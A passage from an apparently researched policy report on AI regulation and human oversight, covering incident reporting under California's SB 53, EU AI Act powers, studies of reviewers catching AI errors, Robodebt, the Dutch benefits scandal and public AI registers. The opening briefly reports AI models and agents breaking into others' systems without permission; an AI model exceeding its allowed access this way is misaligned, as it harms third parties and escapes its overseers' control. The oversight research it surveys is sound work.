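There is reason to be wary of the company's request for a tougher law, since it came while attorneys general were demanding the company's records, and a large developer can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival. But legislators can adopt the suggestion without trusting the motive. The request also makes it harder for the rest of the industry to argue that the present law is enough, because it comes from the company behind the incident.

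The most useful change would be to define an incident as any case in which a model gets into someone else's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. If developers had been required to report every such case, the state would not have needed an investigation to learn the number. The requirement would need some limit, since a model opening one page behind a paywall is less urgent than an attack by 700 agents. Developers could report serious intrusions within days and list minor ones in the quarterly summaries they already send to the state.

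The deterrence calculation suggests a second change, which is to increase penalties with the size of the company. SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of training the model, and other laws use a share of revenue. A third change would let a court stop a dangerous release or test under SB 53 itself, as Anthropic has proposed for risky models. The state would then not have to argue that an AI laboratory is a public nuisance.

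### The EU's powers

The European Union already has versions of all three. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

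For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A fine that size would deter a breach that gained the company the same $20 million, even if the chance of paying it were only about 3.4%. The Commission can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. Bonta, who complains of such answers, has to ask a court for help.

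The EU's reporting rules look broader too. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI and several of its rivals have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet this duty. The code gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. That description fits the Hugging Face attack far better than anything in SB 53, although lawyers could dispute how the duty applies to an experimental model the company has not yet released in Europe.

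How the Commission will use these powers is uncertain, and a fine in the first four months would have been remarkably quick. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the likely pace. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, on 5 December 2025. This was the Commission's first decision that a platform had broken that law.

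Two of the three violations concerned transparency. X had to maintain a public, searchable record of the advertisements it carried, and to give researchers access to its public data. X had an advertising record, but the Commission found that delays and missing details, such as who had paid for an advertisement, defeated its purpose, and that X obstructed researchers. The third violation concerned the blue tick, which X gave to anyone who paid, although users could take it as a sign that X had verified the account. The Commission judged whether the disclosures were useful, which New York City's regulator had largely failed to do with its hiring audits.

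The case against X shows that a regulator can enforce a duty to publish against a hostile company. But the case took two years, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to its Astra models in about seven months. If a case against an AI developer took as long, the model would probably be several generations old by the time the Commission finished. A fine could still punish the company, but to protect anyone while the model was in use, the Commission would need to use its power to order interim changes.

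Enforcement against American companies also strains relations with the US government, which condemned the fine on X as an attack on free speech. Later that month it barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The Commission can expect similar retaliation if it orders an American developer to withdraw a model, so it may use its strongest powers less readily than the AI Act's text suggests.

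## Can human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm. A human reviewer is meant to prevent it, but she can do so only if she can tell an AI system's wrong answers from its right ones. She can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by overturning a right one. Most arguments about human oversight concern the first mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of researchers from several fields, also covers the risks that human intervention introduces.

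### When review adds errors

Suppose an agency's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker reviews all 1,000 and corrects 40% of the errors, or 20. But she also wrongly reverses 10% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 95 errors. After her review, 125 decisions are wrong instead of 50, because she missed 30 errors and added 95.

Even if the reviewer caught all 50 errors, she would still add 95 by reversing correct decisions. She needs to reverse fewer of them. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she reduces the total number of errors only if her catch rate is more than 19 times the rate at which she reverses correct decisions. If she catches 40% of the errors, she has to reverse less than about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

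More generally, let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct decisions that she reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c × e > r × (1 − e)*.

| System's errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
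| 50 | 40% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 125 |
| 50 | 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 | 95 |
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| 300 | 40% | 10% | 120 | 70 | 250 |

In the last row, the same caseworker reduces the errors of a bad system, although she more than doubled those of a good one. At her rates, review helps only if the software is wrong more than 20% of the time. If an agency improves its software, reviewers who used to reduce errors can therefore start adding them, unless they also become more selective.

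The agency could instead send her only the doubtful cases. If the software can pick out 100 cases that contain 30 of its 50 errors, she fixes 12 of those errors and introduces 7 new ones, so the total falls from 50 to 45.

The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Wrongly stopping someone's rent money usually does more harm than paying a dubious claim for another month. In the first example, the caseworker's review is still worthwhile if each error she fixes would have done more than 4.75 times as much harm as each one she adds. An agency might therefore let caseworkers halt a suspension on their own but have them get a second opinion before refusing a claim the software approved.

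A high override rate can mislead an inspector as badly as a low one. The caseworker reversed 115 decisions, which looks like vigorous oversight, but 95 of those reversals were wrong.

### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people who had an AI's advice with people alone and with the AI alone. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average performance. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a caseworker does.

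The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. They were 81% accurate at identifying birds on their own and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

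The same team has since repeated the review for generative AI, this time using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although few of the experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers caution that the agents may have misread some studies and that their own checks were small.

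Results varied so much between experiments in both reviews that the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. The averages also measure typical performance, so a reviewer who makes many small mistakes but stops one disastrous decision would lower the average and could still be worth employing. But if an agency adds reviewers only to improve accuracy, and its software already outperforms its staff, both reviews suggest that it will probably be disappointed.

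### Judges and risk scores

Bail hearings let researchers compare human reviewers' decisions with what later happened. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The judge often has a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime, but is free to ignore it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first to use such a score. Comparing its judges with the algorithm was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge's record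 with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants, so that no judge looked worse merely for being lenient.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

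The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which police had rearrested another released defendant for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people.

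Public scrutiny did not make judges better at catching an algorithm's errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

A judge may also follow an algorithm without believing it. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably by providing an excuse if the defendant reoffends.

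A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced more favourable evidence about human judgement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares bail decisions made with and without a risk assessment that recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but the share of misjudged cases stayed the same. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. A language model also did worse than the judge, though it was much weaker than today's models.

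It is hard to know how much weight to give the Dane County results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, who may have resembled the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic study. The county's algorithm may also have been worse than the mid-Atlantic city's. The two studies don't support a general rule that judges are better or worse than software. They suggest that an authority has to compare its own judges with its own tool.

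### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection, where staff usually have information the software lacks because they have just spoken to the caller.

The tool that Allegheny County began using in August 2016 scores each report from 1 to 20, based on public records on the family. Staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report that the tool marks as "mandatory" to investigate. A software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to study how trained staff respond to a machine's real mistakes. Such opportunities are rare because it would be unethical to plant these mistakes deliberately.

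Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low needed services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They could therefore recognize the tool's mistakes to some extent, but they still sent investigators to more than half of the wrongly marked families. These errors matter because an investigation is an ordeal for a family, even if missing an abused child is worse.

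The "wrong" scores in this study were ones the tool miscalculated, so the study can't show how well staff would notice a correctly calculated score that misjudged the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could look up the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A recruit who has never worked without a score might do worse.

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool's effect on racial disparities, then repeated their analysis when the county sent them better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the corrected figures. If the county had followed the scores alone, it would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children in the reports, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated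 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

The county would also have investigated more children overall under the simulated rule, which may account for part of the difference. But the tool's highest scores were also unequal, marking 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children as mandatory. Staff resisted some of the disparity in the scores but did little to reduce the 7.8-point disparity that existed before the county introduced the tool.

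The new data also reversed one of the original results. The first analysis found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, while the second found it 2 points less accurate. The researchers now think neither analysis settles which is more accurate. Accuracy here meant agreement with the outcomes the tool predicts, but staff also cared about other things.

Grimon and Mills have stronger evidence, from a randomised trial of 4,681 children in Colorado between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and could also see a risk score for randomly chosen families. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved, but the improvement was only just statistically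 significant (*p* = 0.046).

The social workers considered more than the scores when deciding which families to investigate. The algorithm summarised a family's history but had no information about the new allegation, and meeting notes suggest that having the score freed the teams to think about what had changed. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills conclude from simulations that staff with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

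### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

In the experiment that the EDPS cites on professionals who put their employer first, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight protects people from a biased AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that 528 people in Italy and Germany first added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how well a job or loan applicant would perform.

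They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done. Some had no AI, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

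The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always agreeing with it. They ignored much of the useful advice and still absorbed some of the bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they needed guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, but few offices give reviewers either.

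Officials may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants. The researchers suspect that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently broken and in which the authorities had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. If so, that alertness may fade as the scandal receives less attention.

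Gaudeul and colleagues similarly found that the professionals' personal preferences affected their choices, but no more strongly with an AI than without one. A biased reviewer is therefore a problem with or without software, and an agency can't assume that adding a person or a "fair" algorithm will correct the other's bias.

### Errors that look right

Mistakes by current AI systems are often harder for reviewers to notice than an odd risk score, because they appear in fluent prose or in code that runs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes in the work of a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits programs by itself. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one written requirement. The researchers told participants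 in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, almost the same as the imaginary caseworker's catch rate. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so an operator will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Skill seemed to matter, but experience working with AI agents did not. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%.

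Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

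These radiologists could evidently grade the images, since they got about 80% right when the suggestion did not mislead them. Misleading suggestions made them less accurate. This is a good reason to have reviewers record their own answers before seeing the system's, as the Dutch guidance suggests, at least for decisions where there are resources for a second full assessment.

### Ways to improve reviewers

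Explaining the AI's answer is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In a 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

How an AI system explains its advice may matter more than whether it explains it at all. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases to diagnose, some with advice from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses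 hardly improved. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted its first choice 80% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists any better at rejecting errors than a bare diagnosis, which they followed only 31% of the time when it was wrong. The list made them worse, perhaps because five plausible options look like thorough work. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

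Feedback is more promising, though the numbers are small. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed people their results from three tasks, the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. An obvious failure also made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent's code visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If reviewers' attention fades that quickly, an annual test with planted errors would mostly measure how many they miss. An agency that plants errors to improve review should do so often and tell staff immediately what they missed, as airport security does.

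Agencies can also make it easier for reviewers to reject an AI's recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many offices let staff approve a recommendation with one click but ask for a written justification to reject it. Asking for a short reason either way would remove this incentive to agree.

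Another option is to give the person and the software different parts of a task instead of having both make the same decision. In their newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results with this arrangement, although they had too little evidence to show that it was the cause. In a benefits office, the software could check the arithmetic and compare records while the caseworker phones the claimant. She would then spend her time on the part of the job where she knows more than the software, which is where the studies of judges and social workers found people most useful.

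Researchers have done much less to test training and workload limits directly. Work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that language models may help doctors more when the doctors have had training in AI, but a doctor can improve on average without getting better at catching the model's errors. Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. More time probably helps, but it is unclear whether the extra time led people to find the defect, because repairing it also takes time. An agency could test this with its own staff by giving randomly chosen caseworkers a lighter load for a month and planting the same errors in everyone's files.

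### From the laboratory to the office

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of theory and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Such studies can make reviewers look worse than they are. A participant can't phone a claimant for more information and has little to lose by being careless, whereas a social worker who dismisses a report knows that a child may get hurt.

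Laboratory experiments can also make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Participants know that someone is watching, the session ends before they get bored, and they face no backlog or savings target. Errors are also common in these experiments, with wrong suggestions in 30% of the later mammogram cases and a defect in two-thirds of the coding tasks. A caseworker may approve hundreds of correct recommendations before seeing a wrong one, so learned carelessness has time to develop.

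Field studies avoid these problems, but they come from a few American courts and child-protection agencies. The tools studied were simple scoring systems, and staff had information that the tools lacked. That advantage will shrink if agencies give AI systems the recorded call and the full case file as well as the family's history. The child-welfare results are good evidence for keeping people in jobs like the ones studied, but much weaker evidence that people can oversee a system that has all the information they have.

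More accurate systems also leave reviewers less room for mistakes. If the software gets 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong, a caseworker who catches 40% of the errors fixes 4. She adds more errors than she fixes if she reverses more than 4 of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.4%. An agency can't learn whether she meets that standard from planted errors alone, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch them all. It also has to check a sample of her reversals to see how many of the original decisions were correct.

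## Do these checks work on public agencies?

California could sue OpenAI because the state and the company are separate. When a welfare agency breaks a promise, the government that should enforce it usually runs the agency too. Its ministers may have announced the system themselves and may have already budgeted for the savings. A fine only moves public money from one part of government to another. The people affected also can't switch providers, as a bank can if it distrusts an AI developer. A parent who relies on childcare benefit has only one tax office to apply to.

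Public agencies answer to bodies that most companies never face, such as ombudsmen, appeal tribunals and parliamentary committees. Australia and the Netherlands had all of these, and both governments still wrongly pursued people for debts for years.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It used simple arithmetic, not AI in the modern sense. The system compared the earnings that people on benefits reported every fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no payslips, it spread the annual income evenly over the year.

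Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she claimed benefits. Although she reported her earnings correctly, the system would treat A$13,000 as unreported income and demand some of her benefits back.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. The government automated the work to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually made in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. A royal commission that reported in July 2023 concluded that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did" (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). In a Senate committee's report, reprinted by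 Barnold Law (2022), staff said they could not override debt calls a computer had initiated. This is strong evidence for keeping a caseworker with real power over each decision, since one phone call would have cleared the student.

But more senior people could have stopped the scheme, and some knew what was wrong with it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. That year Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, objected that nobody had tested the proposal (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Other public servants told the commission they felt silenced, and some resigned.

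The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined how the scheme got past its checks. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It also finds that another official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The Ombudsman's report that April did not call the scheme unlawful, and the government cited it in the scheme's defence, which shows that an outside checker can end up protecting an agency it depends on for evidence.

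In 2017, the appeals tribunal correctly ruled that the government could not legally enforce debts based on averaging. But each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the tribunal published its decisions only if a case went to a second round of appeal. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and carried on (The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key ruling (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

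Claimants challenged the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first claimant's debt as zero, which threatened to end her case without a ruling on the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and the government conceded that case in November. By then it had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement (The New Daily, 2023), mostly in refunds and cancelled debts.

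The duty in this case was clear, and a competent checker, the tribunal, found the breach more than two years before the scheme ended. But the tribunal lacked the authority to order the department to stop averaging everyone else's income. The Federal Court later said that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes that passage to other agencies.

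Officials faced only mild personal consequences, and these came late. The NACC published its findings of serious corrupt conduct on 11 March 2026, more than ten years after the scheme began, and concluded that it had too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution. The government has accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt in 2017, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems (Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

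### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials, by contrast, were involved throughout the childcare benefits scandal. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some parents lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected families into care.

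From 2012, the Dutch tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the childcare costs, and it regarded dual nationality as suspicious (NL Times, 2020). Under its all-or-nothing reading of the law, a parent who received €10,000 in benefit and paid €300 too little of her own share, for example, would have owed the full €10,000.

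From 2013 the office also used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, with Dutch citizenship as one of its inputs. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. They had the parent's file and a warning, but the system did not show them why the score was high. Even an official who understood the mistake could have done little about it, because the office's policy was to reclaim everything. Parents were no better able to correct it, because the office stopped their payments without giving reasons.

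A human reviewer therefore offered these families little protection. The Dutch case narrows the lesson of Robodebt. A caseworker can protect a claimant from a system's mistake if she can see why the system made it and if the rule she applies allows a sensible answer.

The institutions above the caseworkers failed too. A parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had a role in the injustice (DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). Parliament had passed the strict law, and the highest court for benefit cases upheld the all-or-nothing reading of it until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for one group of parents. That March, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, also advised that it had treated them wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set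 the advice aside, and it did not become public until 2020.

Parents and their lawyer persisted, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL obtained documents the tax office had not published. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, some received pages almost entirely blacked out.

The parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), led the government to resign in January 2021, a far heavier political consequence than any Australian minister faced while in office. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party still came first in the election two months later. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. In February 2024, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple said they were still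 fighting to get their children back from foster care, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

### SyRI

Another Dutch case shows that a court can stop a system without proof that it has harmed particular people. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from several government bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

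On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state has a pressing need to detect fraud, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains that the lack of transparency was a major factor in the decision. The law did not describe the model or give people any way to verify how it worked. An analysis from the University of Antwerp identifies the court's phrase "transparency in the interest of verifiability" as the main lesson.

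People who challenge an agency's algorithm normally have to show that it is biased or inaccurate, which is nearly impossible if the agency keeps it secret. In the SyRI case, however, the judges could not check the government's assurances, and they counted that against the government.

The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended. However, the court had struck down a law and left the state free to write a better one. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a wider data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI". A transparency ruling can stop a secret system, but a government can still build an intrusive one if it documents it better.

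### Public registers of AI

If secrecy lets bad systems survive, governments could counter it by listing every AI system they use. The United States has the largest such list. Federal agencies must report their AI uses every year, and they reported 3,611 for 2025 (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026).

Even the growth in that number is hard to interpret. Government Executive puts it at 105% and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which it attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025),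 from the White House budget office (OMB), also doesn't require agencies to list every use of ordinary commercial software separately unless the use is "high-impact".

The inventory's high-impact entries matter most because they cover systems that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies listed 445 of these systems in 2025, three years into the exercise, and had to describe how they test and monitor them and handle appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for systems already in use lacked some of the required information about managing risk. GAO, the congressional auditor, had earlier told 15 of the 23 agencies it reviewed to correct their inventories.

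An agency can also take a system out of this category by redefining it. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's rules cover AI only if it is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings matched entries from the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine Justice Department systems for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

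This resembles the gap in New York City's hiring law, and it makes human oversight and transparency work against each other. An agency that has a caseworker confirm every suspension can say that the caseworker, not the software, is the principal basis for the decision. The system is then exempt from the safeguards meant for dangerous software, even if the caseworker approves everything it recommends. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

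In April 2026, agencies had to bring certain high-impact systems up to minimum standards or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. The added detail is useful, and some systems may have deserved a lower rating, but relabelling a system does not help the people it affects. Because both versions were public, outsiders could at least notice the edits and ask about them.

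Britain's register is much smaller. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences public decisions or deals directly with the public. Ministers have given different counts of these records. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in July that there were over 70, and Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, said in November that there were "over 36". *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the total later reached 125, and that the government had met its target of publishing records for every tool departments had identified as of March 2025.

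That is less complete than it sounds, because departments identified the tools themselves and the target excluded their associated public bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions where publication could harm law enforcement or let people game a process. A fraud detector like SyRI could qualify for an exemption on both grounds. In March 2026 officials evaluated whether the records increased public understanding and trust (Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*). Evidence of whether anyone had used a record to challenge a decision would be more useful.

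Australia has required its agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many were hard to find or contained little information (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

Amsterdam and Helsinki went further and opened public algorithm registers in 2020. Amsterdam later built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, tried to remove its biases, and tested it on real applications in 2023. The model was still biased and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city dropped it. Green wants a similar trial before launch for every such system. Amsterdam's trial revealed bias that a register entry would not have revealed, and it worked because the city measured the results and was willing to give up a project it had spent years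 on.

### Face recognition and arrests

Police departments have made one of the clearest promises about human oversight of AI. Their policies commonly treat a face recognition match as an investigative lead and forbid officers to arrest anyone based on a match alone. Arrests create records, so outsiders can sometimes check whether officers followed the rule.

A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 examined whether police corroborated facial recognition matches before making arrests. Reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. At 17 of the 40, the records were too vague to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 (65%) had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime (Biometric Update's *Problem with police use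 of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*). These departments are not a random sample, and the figure does not mean that 65% of arrests broke the corroboration rule. Still, breaches turned up in most of the departments whose records could reveal them.

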